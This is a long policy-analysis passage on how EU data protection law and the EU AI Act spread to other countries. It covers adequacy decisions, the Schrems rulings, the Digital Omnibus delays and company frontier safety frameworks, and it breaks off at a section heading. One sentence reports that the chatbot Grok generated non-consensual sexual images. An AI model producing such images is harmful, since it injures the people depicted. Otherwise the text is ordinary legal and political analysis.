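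The Australian legal scholar Graham Greenleaf has counted data privacy laws since 2011. His *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws* lists the countries that had a national law by March 2025. An average of 3.3 countries a year have passed their first such law since 1973, and 5.4 a year since 2020. In his earlier surveys, a law counted if it covered most of the private sector or the national public sector, provided for some official enforcement, and roughly met the minimum principles of two international texts from 1980 and 1981. Those texts are older than the Directive, so the total of 172 doesn't measure how many countries copied the EU.

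Using a different definition, Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey counted fewer countries at about the same time in *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, written for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Greenleaf's *Global data privacy laws 2025* (2025) found that only 12 more countries had adopted laws in 2023 and 2024, and concluded for the first time that revisions of existing laws had become more important than new ones. The EU's influence therefore depends increasingly on whether countries use its rules as a model when they revise their own.

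### How an adequacy decision works

A European company that wants to send personal data abroad usually signs a contract with the recipient, using clauses written by the European Commission. It must also check whether the destination country's law allows the recipient to honour the contract. An adequacy decision makes both steps unnecessary for an entire country, because transfers there count as transfers within the EU.

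The Commission examines much more than the text of a country's data protection law. It looks at whether people can enforce their rights in court, whether an independent authority supervises companies, and how easily the police and intelligence agencies can obtain data. The country does not need a copy of the GDPR, but its protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* sets out the formal steps:

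1. The Commission proposes a decision, usually after years of talks.
2. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, gives an opinion.
3. Representatives of the member states approve the proposal.
4. The Commission adopts the decision.

The Commission must then review the decision at least every four years, and can suspend or repeal it if protection has weakened. The EU's Court of Justice can also strike it down.

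In November 2026, sixteen countries and territories held an adequacy decision. Eleven of these decisions were made under the Directive, and Reed Smith's *11 retain EU data transfer adequacy* lists their holders as Andorra, Argentina, Canada, the Faroe Islands, Guernsey, the Isle of Man, Israel, Jersey, New Zealand, Switzerland and Uruguay. Japan, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States followed under the GDPR, although the American decision covers only companies that join a dedicated programme. Brazil became the sixteenth in January 2026. Kenya would be the first African country on the list. It finished technical negotiations in November 2026, but both sides still had to adopt the arrangement formally, according to Capital FM's *Kenya, EU conclude talks on landmark data adequacy deal*.

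This procedure gives adopters a reason to keep consulting the EU after they have copied its law. Countries that borrowed from the US Constitution never had such a reason to keep consulting the US. The procedure also bars adopters from passing the data they receive to a third country with much weaker protection, so it is hard for them to become the centre of a network with looser rules while keeping their access to European data.

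### The Schrems judgments

The Commission has twice approved an arrangement with the United States that the Court of Justice later struck down. In 2000 it accepted Safe Harbour, a scheme in which American companies promised to follow European privacy principles. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data protection authority about Facebook's transfers of his data. The authority refused to investigate because the Commission had already declared Safe Harbour adequate. In 2015 the court invalidated the Safe Harbour decision and ruled that "adequate" protection meant protection essentially equivalent to the EU's.

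A successor, Privacy Shield, lasted from 2016 to 2020, and more than 5,000 companies signed up to it. In a second case involving Schrems, the court found that American law did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no effective way to challenge it.

The United States then changed its own rules. In 2022 President Biden ordered intelligence agencies to limit their access to Europeans' data and created a body to hear complaints. The Commission issued a new decision in 2023. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *First review of EU-US Data Privacy Framework* reports that a year later the Commission found the promised safeguards in place. A French politician challenged the new arrangement in the EU's General Court, lost in September 2025, and appealed.

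A European court thus influenced how American intelligence agencies handle data, even though Congress had not passed a general data protection law before any of the three decisions. But the United States did little more than it needed to restore the flow of data, and a later president can revoke Biden's order. Critics also accuse the EU of a double standard, because its treaties leave national security to the member states and it has less control over their intelligence agencies than one would expect from its demands on foreign ones.

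### South Korea: from special rules to general law

South Korea passed its Personal Information Protection Act in 2011 and later sought an adequacy decision. Its data protection commission was an obstacle because other parts of the government handled most enforcement. A reform in 2020 made the commission independent and gave it powers to investigate and penalise companies. The reform also let companies use pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, for statistics and research. Korean industry had wanted this, so adequacy was not the reform's only purpose.

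Korea addressed the remaining differences from the GDPR with binding Supplementary Rules for data from Europe. For example, Korean law exempted pseudonymised data from several duties, and one of the rules limited companies' use of this exemption for European data. Korean companies therefore had to protect Europeans' data more strictly than Koreans' data in a few respects. The Commission adopted its adequacy decision in December 2021.

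Korea amended its law in 2023 and 2025, and the European Commission's *first review of the functioning of the adequacy decision* (2026) found that the amended law now includes some of the Supplementary Rules, including the rule on pseudonymised data and a limit on sending data onwards to third countries. Korea will revoke those Supplementary Rules because the same protection now covers all personal data, wherever a company collected it. The 2023 amendments also introduced a right to data portability and safeguards against automated decisions, both of which the GDPR already contained.

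Korea could probably have kept its access to European data by protecting only that data, so its decision to extend the rules to everyone is good evidence that the EU's influence went beyond the bargain. However, Korea may have had other reasons. A single set of rules is easier for companies and officials to apply, and data portability suited Korea's plans to let people move their records between service providers. The Commission also has an interest in presenting its procedure as a success.

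Korea also changes its law without waiting for European instructions. Chambers' *PIPA Amendment Passes National Assembly Plenary Session* describes another amendment, which requires some companies to get board approval before they appoint or dismiss a chief privacy officer. The GDPR has no such requirement.

In September 2025, Korea also recognised the EU's data protection as equivalent to its own, which allows data to flow freely from Korea to Europe. Brazil adopted a similar decision about the EU on the same day that the EU approved Brazil, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted implementing decision on adequate level of protection*. Both countries could now, in principle, withdraw their approval if the EU weakened the GDPR. They would have a lot to lose by doing so, but the EU is no longer the only one judging whether others' data protection is good enough.

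### China: European terms, Chinese purposes

Much of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, resembles the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Companies need a legal basis for using personal data, people can ask to see, correct or delete their data, and risky uses require an impact assessment. The law also applies to foreign companies that serve people in China. Its maximum fine is 5% of annual turnover, slightly above the GDPR's 4%.

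But the main supervisor is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also controls online content and answers to the Communist Party leadership. The law's restrictions on data exports protect the state as well as individuals. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) describes three routes for sending data abroad, which are a government security assessment, a standard contract and certification. The security assessment is mandatory for the largest exports and considers risks to national security. The GDPR has no such screening. Chinese law also allows countermeasures against countries whose data protection rules discriminate against China.

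In 2022 the regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) under this law and two others. It had opened its investigation two days after Didi listed its shares in New York, and it accused the company of endangering national security as well as violating users' privacy.

China has reshaped the European model for its own purposes and has no adequacy decision to lose, so its officials have little reason to care how the Court of Justice interprets a term that appears in both laws. India is in a similar position. Its 2023 law reverses the EU's approach to data transfers, allowing them to every country except those the government restricts.

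### A rival certificate and a departing member

The Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) Forum offers another way to decide whether data will be safe abroad, by certifying companies rather than countries. The system began in 2011 within Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a group of Pacific Rim economies. In 2022 the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Philippines, Singapore and Taiwan established a separate forum that economies elsewhere could join. A company applies to an approved certifier, which checks its practices against a common list of requirements, while member countries can keep quite different laws.

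Canada, Japan and South Korea belong to the forum and also hold adequacy decisions, which the EU has used to limit the reach of the rival system. Japanese law lets companies send data to recipients with a CBPR certificate, but the special rules Japan accepted for European data in 2019 do not allow this. Korea helped to found the certification system, but its law does not accept CBPR certificates as a basis for transfers, and the European Commission, in its 2026 review, invites Korea's data protection authority to state this clearly.

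The forum offers governments a competing template. Its principles come from guidelines that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development issued in 1980, and its system is older than the GDPR. Its main attraction is that governments can join without rewriting their laws to satisfy the EU. So even if the forum grows at the EU's expense, the copying of EU rules will not be the main reason.

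Britain is a better test of whether a country that copies the EU's rules closely later moves away from them, because it kept the GDPR almost word for word when it left the EU. British courts no longer have to follow new European rulings. One bill would have freed companies from keeping records of low-risk processing, but the government abandoned it before the 2024 election. The next bill, which DLA Piper's *Data Protection* called "incremental reform, rather than radical change", became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act gives companies more freedom to make automated decisions and lets Britain approve data transfers to countries whose protection is "not materially lower" than its own.

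The prospect of losing adequacy probably limited how far Britain departed from EU rules. The EU's original adequacy decisions for Britain were due to expire in June 2025, just as Britain was finishing its new law, so the Commission extended them by six months to allow time to assess it. The Commission then renewed them until 2031, according to Digital Watch's *EU renews UK data adequacy decisions until 2031*. Britain has used its independence cautiously so far, but it issues its own adequacy decisions, including one for South Korea in 2022.

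### The EU loosens its own law

The EU is now reconsidering parts of the law that others copied. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital rules. According to Mondaq's *EU Omnibus*, it would have changed the definition of personal data so that the same information could be personal for one company but not for another that had no reasonable means of identifying anyone from it.

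On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed on its position. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council would keep the existing definition of personal data but add an article on when pseudonymised data count as personal. Companies would have to report a breach to the authorities only if it was likely to put people at high risk, and they would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72.

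The Council's text would also make it easier to use personal data for AI without consent. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that Schrems called this "digital expropriation". His organisation, noyb, also fears that user IDs and internet addresses would often fall outside the law. The law firm Lewis Silkin instead links the article on pseudonymised data to an existing court ruling, so lawyers disagree about how much the article would change.

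By late November the European Parliament had not adopted its position, and Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) notes that negotiations could not begin until it did. On 24 November Parliament approved a smaller change in a separate package, Omnibus IV. Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD* (2026) reports that the package exempts companies with fewer than 1,000 employees from keeping full records of their data processing, except for high-risk activities. The previous threshold was 250. The Council still had to approve the package formally, according to Entrevue's *European Union*.

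Britain's abandoned bill had offered companies similar relief, though there is no sign that the EU got the idea from Britain. The EU wants to reduce costs for its companies. Any resulting loss of prestige for the GDPR abroad would come from the EU's own decision, whether or not anyone had copied the law.

### Do adopters follow the EU's changes?

Many adopters followed the EU in its biggest change, when it replaced the Directive with the GDPR. The Commission reviewed the eleven oldest adequacy decisions in January 2024 and kept them all. Digital Watch's *European Commission maintains adequacy decisions for data flows to 11 countries* says the review cited "GDPR-inspired reforms". Switzerland, for instance, had brought a thoroughly revised law into force a few months earlier. But Argentina and Canada kept their status even though their main laws dated from 2000, so the Commission does not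 always require a new statute.

Countries outside the adequacy system also updated their laws. In December 2024, Albania replaced its 2008 law with one explicitly aligned with the GDPR, according to CEPA, an American think tank. But Albania is a candidate for EU membership, so it has to adopt EU law anyway.

In all these cases adopters were making their laws stricter. Nobody knows yet whether they would also follow the EU in relaxing its rules, because the main proposals to relax them are not in force. The adequacy procedure gives adopters no reason to follow, since a law that remains stricter than the GDPR would still pass. Korea recently tightened its rules on pseudonymised data, and may keep them even if the EU decides that such data often fall outside its own law. Korean companies could press for the same relief as their European competitors, as they did over chemicals, but the Commission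 could not require Korea to grant it.

### Market power or influence?

A sceptic could say that adequacy shows how much other countries value the European market, but shows little about whether they find European ideas appealing. The European Commission (2026) emphasises that free data flows support trade with Korea worth more than €150 billion a year. The United States reformed its surveillance rules only after the Court of Justice invalidated two arrangements that US companies relied on.

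But a leader's interpretation influences other countries only if they have a reason to accept it, and access to European data is one. Foreign judges lost nothing when they stopped citing the US Supreme Court, but if a Korean regulator ignored the Court of Justice, Korean companies could lose their easy access to European customers' data. Market power is therefore part of how the EU keeps its authority over what the rules mean.

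Market power is also not enough to make a government accept European scrutiny. The EU trades far more with China than with Korea, yet China has not accepted such scrutiny of its courts and security agencies. Access seems to work as an incentive where a government already shares enough of the EU's aims to tolerate that scrutiny. CEPA likewise attributes the spread of European-style privacy laws to shared concerns as well as to the wish to keep data flowing.

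The sceptic's argument is also weaker on the EU's reach. Thirty of the countries with data privacy laws belong to the EU or the European Economic Area and need no adequacy decision. Well over a hundred of the others have no decision. Some may hope for one, but many have little prospect of getting it and must have had other reasons to legislate. The argument is strongest on how long the EU's authority will last, because authority that depends on access should shrink as access loses value.

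### Data protection on the four measures

The EU's reach is wide and probably still growing, but its extent depends on how many of the 172 laws are based on European ones. Some came before the Directive, and others were influenced as much by the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention, which countries outside Europe can join, as by EU law.

The direct-source share is unknown for the same reason. The share matters less here than in competition law, because even a country that copied its text from a neighbour must still deal directly with the Commission to get an adequacy decision.

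Adopters with something to gain have followed the EU closely when it tightened its rules. The record is much more mixed in competition law, where most adopters had no comparable reward. If the Digital Omnibus passes, it will be the first real test of whether adopters also follow when the EU loosens its rules.

The EU has more authority over how data protection rules are interpreted among the sixteen holders of its adequacy decisions than the United States has over any of the constitutions or competition laws that drew on its own. Outside that group, the EU's authority is weak, as China's law shows. Copying has not visibly reduced it, and Britain and Korea, which adopted European rules in great detail, have stayed close to them. But both want to keep their access to European data, so this is poor evidence of what they would do without that incentive.

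## The EU AI Act: imitation abroad and delay at home

The EU hoped its AI Act would repeat the worldwide success of its data protection law. When the Council of the EU approved the Act in May 2024, it said the law "can set a global standard". Two and a half years later, only a few governments have passed anything similar, and the EU has postponed the Act's most demanding duties before any company had to fulfil them. The EU is still negotiating plans to relax its data protection law, but it has already relaxed the AI Act, so one can check whether governments that adopted similar AI laws then relaxed theirs.

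### What the Act requires

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, which rates citizens by their behaviour. Systems used in hiring, credit decisions, education or policing usually count as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, document how the systems work, allow for human oversight and assess whether the systems meet the rules before selling them. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) counts 44 of the Act's 113 articles as covering high-risk systems. Chatbots and image generators face lighter rules, mainly a duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine or machine-made content. Most other systems face few, if any, new duties.

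After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, legislators added rules for general-purpose models, on which developers build other systems. Providers of these models must publish a summary of their training data, respect EU copyright law and give those developers technical information. Stricter duties, including safety tests and incident reports, apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) cites an estimate that twelve developers have probably trained models above this threshold, seven of them American and one European.

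The Act covers companies anywhere in the world if they sell an AI system in the EU or if people there use its output. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. For most other breaches the limit is €15 million or 3%.

### The forecast and the laws that followed

In 2022, while the Act was still a proposal, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung tried to predict which parts of it would spread. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of their report, they tentatively expected both forms of the Brussels effect, through companies and through foreign legislation. They thought large American technology companies with high-risk systems were the most likely to follow the EU's rules outside Europe. Once a company has built a version that satisfies the EU, selling it elsewhere may be more profitable than maintaining two versions.

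Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted only a limited Brussels effect. It noted that EU lawmakers were citing the effect as a reason to pass the Act quickly.

South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. It places special duties on "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, and requires labels on AI-generated content. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* finds that the law borrows the EU's language of risk and transparency but not its heavy checks before launch. Officials can order changes once a system is on the market, and outside certification is voluntary. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about €21,000. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the EU's maximum fine is €700 million, more than 30,000 times as much.

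CEPA somewhat exaggerates the contrast by implying that the EU always requires outside audits. As Crum explains, providers of high-risk systems mostly certify themselves under the EU Act too. But they have to do so before they sell the system, and they need much more extensive documentation.

Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The law divides systems into high, medium and low risk and requires conformity assessments for high-risk ones. The medium tier covers systems that could mislead people who don't realise they are dealing with AI, much like the EU's lighter tier. Vietnam also prohibits certain acts, but one of these is spreading fake content that threatens national security, a ban that serves the state as well as individuals.

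Brazil's bill is closer to the EU's approach than either of these laws. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* describes it as inspired by the EU's framework, with more emphasis on fundamental rights. For example, people could contest an automated decision and ask for a human to review it. The Senate approved the bill in December 2024, after industry won some concessions on high-risk systems, but the Chamber of Deputies had not voted on it by the start of 2026.

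Japan chose a different model. Its AI Act, in force since September 2025, promotes AI research and use and imposes no fines. Kamath and Teevan (2025), in *Beyond the 'Brussels effect'*, quote the Japanese government's aim "to avoid excessive regulation" and trace this approach to non-binding principles Japan had been developing since the 2010s.

| | Taken from or shared with the EU Act | Changed | Left out | Does the text cite the EU? |
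|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's law | Duties for sensitive uses, labels for AI content, reach over foreign companies | Supervision mostly after launch, low fines, support for industry | Outright bans, fines based on turnover | No |
| Vietnam's law | Risk tiers, conformity assessment, labels for AI content | Three tiers, prohibitions that also protect the state | Fines of up to 7% of turnover | No |
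| Brazil's bill | Risk tiers, bans, assessment of high-risk systems | More rights for individuals, payment for copyrighted works used in training | The EU's system of product standards and conformity marks | No, but the legal experts who drafted it discussed the EU's proposal in their report |
| Japan's law | General aims such as transparency | Voluntary cooperation with government guidance | Risk tiers, bans, fines | No |

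Legislators rarely cite foreign laws in a statute, so a law that doesn't mention the EU may still have drawn on its rules. Korea, like the EU, imposes safety duties on AI models trained with a very large amount of computing power. But its threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's and the same as in a 2023 executive order by US President Biden, which suggests that the Korean rules also had an American source.

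Few other countries have followed the EU. CEPA found that Peru had passed two laws that echo the Act but lacked the capacity to enforce them. Canada's AI bill lapsed in January 2025, when its parliament was suspended ahead of an election. Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Singapore preferred existing laws or guidance. Norway is incorporating the Act into its own law, but it belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA) and so adopts many EU rules. Switzerland, which is outside the EEA, rejected the Act's approach and chose to implement the Council of Europe's AI convention through smaller changes to existing laws.

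So far, the forecast has been too optimistic about legislation, though Siegmann and Anderljung predicted only that parts of the Act would spread and set no deadline. The European model of competition law took decades to overtake the American one. The GDPR spread faster. Brazil passed a similar law in August 2018, three months after the regulation took effect. But the GDPR built on a Directive that other governments had known for more than twenty years.

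### Why so few governments copied the Act

Governments gain less by copying the AI Act than by copying the GDPR, because the AI Act offers no reward comparable to an adequacy decision. A Korean company that sells a hiring system in the EU has to comply with the AI Act no matter how closely Korean law resembles it.

The Act is also hard for other countries to copy. European competition law spread partly because it was detailed enough for inexperienced officials to apply. The AI Act is longer, but much of it depends on technical standards that European standards bodies had not finished when it became law in 2024, so a country that copied the text then would have lacked the standards needed to apply it. CEPA cites the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo, who calls the Act a "patchwork" of product safety rules, fundamental rights tests and voluntary codes.

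Other governments also came to see AI more as an economic opportunity than as a risk. Trend's *AI regulation takes back seat as countries pursue innovation, investment* reports a December 2026 speech by Elizabeth Wiltshire, who worked on the Act for GSMA, the mobile industry association. She recalled that after legislators agreed on the Act in early 2024, several countries were drafting laws on the EU's model. By the AI Action Summit in Paris about a year later, political leaders were talking about investment and competitiveness instead. Wiltshire represents an industry with an interest in light regulation, but her account fits the record of the countries CEPA surveyed.

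### Companies that cite the Act

Companies might still spread the EU's rules where governments do not. *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, is the largest study of how companies describe their own AI governance. A language model searched the public reports and policies of 2,972 companies, and analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample. Companies could also review and add to the results in a survey. Only 13% of the companies claimed to follow a formal AI governance framework. Of these, 53% cited the EU AI Act, 12% a US government agency's risk management framework, and 10% international technical standards.

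Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* uses the same data and reports that 47% of the companies citing the Act have headquarters outside the EU. American companies make up 35% of this group, even though the United States has no general federal AI law. Information technology companies make up nearly 40% of it.

The 47% figure covers only companies that cited the Act, and few companies outside the EU did. Only about 386 companies in the sample claimed to follow any framework. The Act was the most popular, cited by about 205 of them, and about 96 of those were based outside the EU. But at least 2,296 companies in the sample, or 77%, were based outside the EU. Only about 4% of them cited the Act, compared with at least 16% of EU companies.

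Citing a law is also much weaker evidence of influence than complying with it. A company can mention a law in its annual report with almost no effort, and the duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply when the researchers collected their data. Companies disclosed much less about their practices. Across the whole sample, 72% reported no assessment of the impact of their AI systems, and only 12.4% reported a policy to ensure human oversight. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO counted a practice only where they found explicit evidence of it, so some companies may do more than these figures show.

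A foreign headquarters also doesn't show that a company follows the Act voluntarily. Hajdari's article introduces these companies as having no legal obligation to do so, but the Act binds any of them that sell AI systems in the EU. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, insists on separating this legal reach from the other things people call the Brussels effect. The survey didn't collect data on whether the companies apply the Act's rules to customers outside the EU, which would be needed to show that the EU's influence extends beyond its legal reach.

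Large American companies seem to comply within Europe. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, attributes this to the size of the European market and the companies' high profit margins there (Hersey 2025, *US AI companies obey EU rules, lawmaker says*). Some of these companies have accepted parts of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. The other half of Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast, about high-risk systems sold outside Europe, can't be tested until the duties for those systems apply.

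### The Digital Omnibus on AI

Those duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect less than a week earlier and postponed them. According to the National Law Review, stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, now have until 2 December 2027. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices.

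The Omnibus also softened some duties. Companies must still promote knowledge of AI among their staff, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. Developers of any AI system, not only high-risk ones, may now use sensitive personal data, such as information about race or health, to detect bias.

In other respects the EU kept or tightened its rules. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in place, and *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* mentions new enforcement powers for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those models. The Act's transparency duties for chatbots and generated content were in force by October 2026, according to Baker Botts' *AI Legal Watch* (2026). The Omnibus also added a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, which applies from December 2026 according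 to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, published by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

In the regulation's preamble, the European Union (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The evidence for this is good. Companies would have had to meet requirements without knowing which tests satisfied them. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, based on interviews with European companies and civil society groups, had already identified the development of standards as an obstacle. The missing standards concerned high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the duties for these systems longest. But late standards cannot explain why the EU also weakened the duty to train staff.

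Concern about competitiveness can explain the delay. In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the Commission that Europe was falling behind economically. The Commission then proposed several packages to cut regulation, including rules on the climate and environmental reporting. The delay to the AI rules was therefore part of a much wider change of policy. Kamath and Teevan note that European industry had asked for it. They doubt that regulation is the main reason for Europe's weak technology sector, and blame its fragmented market more. Even if they are right, the Commission could have acted because it believed regulation was the problem.

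PISM gives more weight to pressure from the United States and its technology companies. It notes that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by a third in two years to €151 million a year, and that American officials threatened tariffs. The pressure was real, but its effect on the AI Act is uncertain. According to CEPA, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European officials that the Omnibus did not go far enough, and tied lower steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in two other laws, on digital markets and online platforms, which the Omnibus did not change. If American pressure had been decisive, the Omnibus would probably also have eased the duties for the most powerful models, most of whose developers are American. In September 2026 Nagrath was still complaining that the Act burdened American companies more than Chinese ones.

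Late standards probably determined which duties the EU postponed, while worries about competitiveness made it willing to reopen the Act at all. American pressure may have made it more willing. None of these causes is related to other countries copying the law.

### Did other governments follow the delay?

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It became law eight months later. If adopters follow a leader's changes, we would expect some to have postponed or softened their own rules after the proposal.

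South Korea comes closest to having followed the EU's delay. Its law took effect on schedule in January 2026, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. It had announced this grace period shortly before the Commission published its proposal for a delay, so it was not reacting to the proposal itself. The wider debate in Europe may have influenced Korean officials, since the Commission had been considering a pause for months. But Korean companies' requests for more time and the government's wish to promote the country's AI industry are enough to explain the grace period.

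Vietnam's National Assembly, by contrast, passed its AI law three weeks after the Commission proposed delaying the European one. The law gave systems already in use an extra year to comply, or eighteen months in health, education and finance. Even the longer period ends in September 2027, three months before the EU's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin.

Brazil's bill had been moving slowly for years, so its lack of progress in late 2025 is little evidence of the Omnibus's influence. Canada's bill had lapsed ten months before the Commission proposed the Omnibus. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that American lawyers described as influenced by the EU's approach, but postponed it in August 2025, also before the proposal.

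Several governments thus became more cautious about regulating AI around the same time, some of them before the EU. This looks more like separate reactions to the same worries about cost and competition than like diffusion. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett's rule is to assume that governments decided independently until the timing shows otherwise, and it applies to relaxing laws as well as adopting them.

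The result is also what one would expect when other countries have written a rule into their own law. Korea and Vietnam didn't need the EU's permission to start, and the EU's postponement didn't stop them. For now, both are applying duties for sensitive uses of AI that the EU itself has yet to apply, although Korea's duties are much lighter and do not yet carry fines.

Norway is likely to follow the EU more closely, because the Omnibus, like the Act, is marked as relevant to the European Economic Area.

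### Is the Brussels effect fading?

Many commentators treated the Omnibus as proof that the Brussels effect was ending. CEPA describes a "Washington Pull" that, together with Europe's own wish for more innovation, is drawing the EU towards the more permissive American approach. PISM argues that EU rules become less credible as a global norm when the EU fails to apply them, and that the United States and China may then set the norms.

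This argument is plausible for governments that have yet to choose a model, since a parliament has little reason to take the political risk of passing a strict law when the EU has postponed its own. But the argument can't explain why so few countries had copied the Act by November 2025, because most of the governments in CEPA's survey had already turned away from it when it was still due to apply in full. The EU also had little influence over AI legislation to lose, so "fading" describes its reputation better than its actual following.

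Kamath and Teevan think the Brussels effect is becoming more like a partnership. They point out that countries were dissatisfied with it long before the Omnibus, because it gave them no say and produced rules unsuited to local conditions. Brazil, for instance, dropped a bill modelled on the EU's Digital Markets Act and then proposed to amend its existing competition law, drawing on German, Japanese and British experience. India added to its data protection law a technical system for managing people's consent. Kamath and Teevan want the EU to develop open technical protocols and standards with countries such as India, Brazil and Japan.

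The examples from Brazil and India show adopters taking control of borrowed rules, much as Acharya's account of localisation would predict. They are weaker evidence that a partnership is under way, since both countries made the changes on their own and neither example concerns an AI law. It is also unclear what Japan, which has chosen to have very few AI rules, would gain from writing them jointly with the EU. If the partnership came about, the EU would deliberately give up part of its central place in the hope that jointly written rules would attract more adopters.

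Others see the effect reviving. An article in The Brussels Times bases this view on Thomson Reuters Foundation data and three features of the Act: companies must comply to sell in the EU, the Act reaches companies based elsewhere, and the fines are high. Companies may also find it too complicated to run separate AI governance systems for different markets. This last point deserves more attention than the citation count. A company can easily limit a feature to Europe, as Apple did with rival app stores, but it is harder to split a risk review by market when the review takes place while engineers are still designing the product. If the Act changes how companies develop AI rather than what the finished product can do, it may spread further than the Digital Markets Act did.

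According to the same article, however, "influence is not the same as impact", and American companies have responded to earlier EU laws by creating special versions for Europe. The article was also written when companies expected the duties for high-risk systems to apply within months, from August 2026. Those duties have since been postponed, so companies have less reason to reorganise their work now.

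Crum thinks the Brussels effect was the wrong model for AI from the start. He sees the Act as fitting experimentalist governance, a theory developed by the political scientists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. It describes regulators who face a common problem and don't know which rules will work. Each tries its own approach, watches the others' results, and copies selectively, and none sets the standard for all. Over time their rules may converge on what has proved effective, or stay different where conditions differ.

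The first part of his argument concerns the technology. Laws on privacy or defamation could build on long experience, but nobody yet knows how much harm AI will cause or in what form. Companies also want some regulation, because customers won't buy products they don't trust. AI applications are easy to adapt to different markets, unlike a social network, which is most useful when everyone uses the same version. A maker of cars or medical devices can install different software for different countries.

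The other part concerns the Act itself, which Crum regards as mostly a set of procedures. It leaves the detailed standards to be worked out later, with foreign experts and companies taking part. It also contains two competing strategies, since national authorities supervise most high-risk systems while the Commission supervises general-purpose models. He thinks other countries are unlikely to copy such an open-ended law as a whole, although they may take specific parts, such as the bans.

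South Korea fits this account well. It adopted the idea of special duties for sensitive uses, added what looks like an American computing threshold, and left out the bans. But Crum's account of the market holds only for applications. He expected AI to be less concentrated than internet platforms, while Nagrath cites figures showing that American chatbots get more than 95% of chatbot traffic in Europe. Because so few companies provide the most powerful models, EU rules for those models could still influence products everywhere.

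There is also little sign yet of the learning that experimentalism predicts. The theory would be confirmed if the EU revised its rules because it had seen better results abroad, but it revised them because its own standards were late and its companies complained. PISM attributes the new ban on sexual images to a scandal over Grok, a chatbot that had generated such pictures, rather than to any foreign law. Regulators with different rules are not necessarily experimenting together, so experimentalism explains why the EU lacks imitators better than it describes what other regulators are doing.

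### The Act on the four measures

The AI Act has influenced few governments, far fewer than EU competition law has. Korea, Vietnam and Peru have laws with recognisable elements of the Act, Norway is adopting it as a member of the European Economic Area, and Brazil may follow. Copying can hardly have displaced the EU from its central place in AI regulation, because few governments copied the Act and most of the others turned away from it without trying it. The Act has wider influence among companies, at least within the European market.

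The share of countries with similar laws that drew directly on the EU's Act is unknown. Korea seems to have combined European and American ideas, and Vietnam passed its law a year after Korea did, so its drafters could have learned from the EU or from Korea. Companies covered by the Act take its rules directly from the EU.

No country without a treaty obligation has clearly followed the EU's postponement. A better test will come if the EU applies its high-risk duties in December 2027. Korea would then have to decide whether to start imposing fines and whether to raise them. If Brazil has passed its bill by then, it could compare its own rules with European rules that companies are obeying.

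The EU has no authority to interpret foreign AI laws. Korean officials decide which systems are high-impact and, unlike Korea's data protection regulator, they risk nothing if they disagree with the EU. The EU has much more authority over companies that sell in Europe. The Omnibus increased that authority for general-purpose models but postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

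## Company safety frameworks: from Anthropic's policy to industry practice and law

The EU's rules for developers of the most powerful AI models resemble rules that AI companies had already written for themselves. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. Such a framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a company tests its models for and what safeguards each level of capability requires. By the end of 2025, eleven other developers had published one, and the EU, California and New York had written the idea into laws or official codes. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the strictest promise in its own framework, to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards were not ready.

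Anthropic is in a weaker position than the EU or the United States. It cannot deny market access to companies that ignore its rules, and the companies that copy it are its competitors.

### One threshold, from test to safeguard

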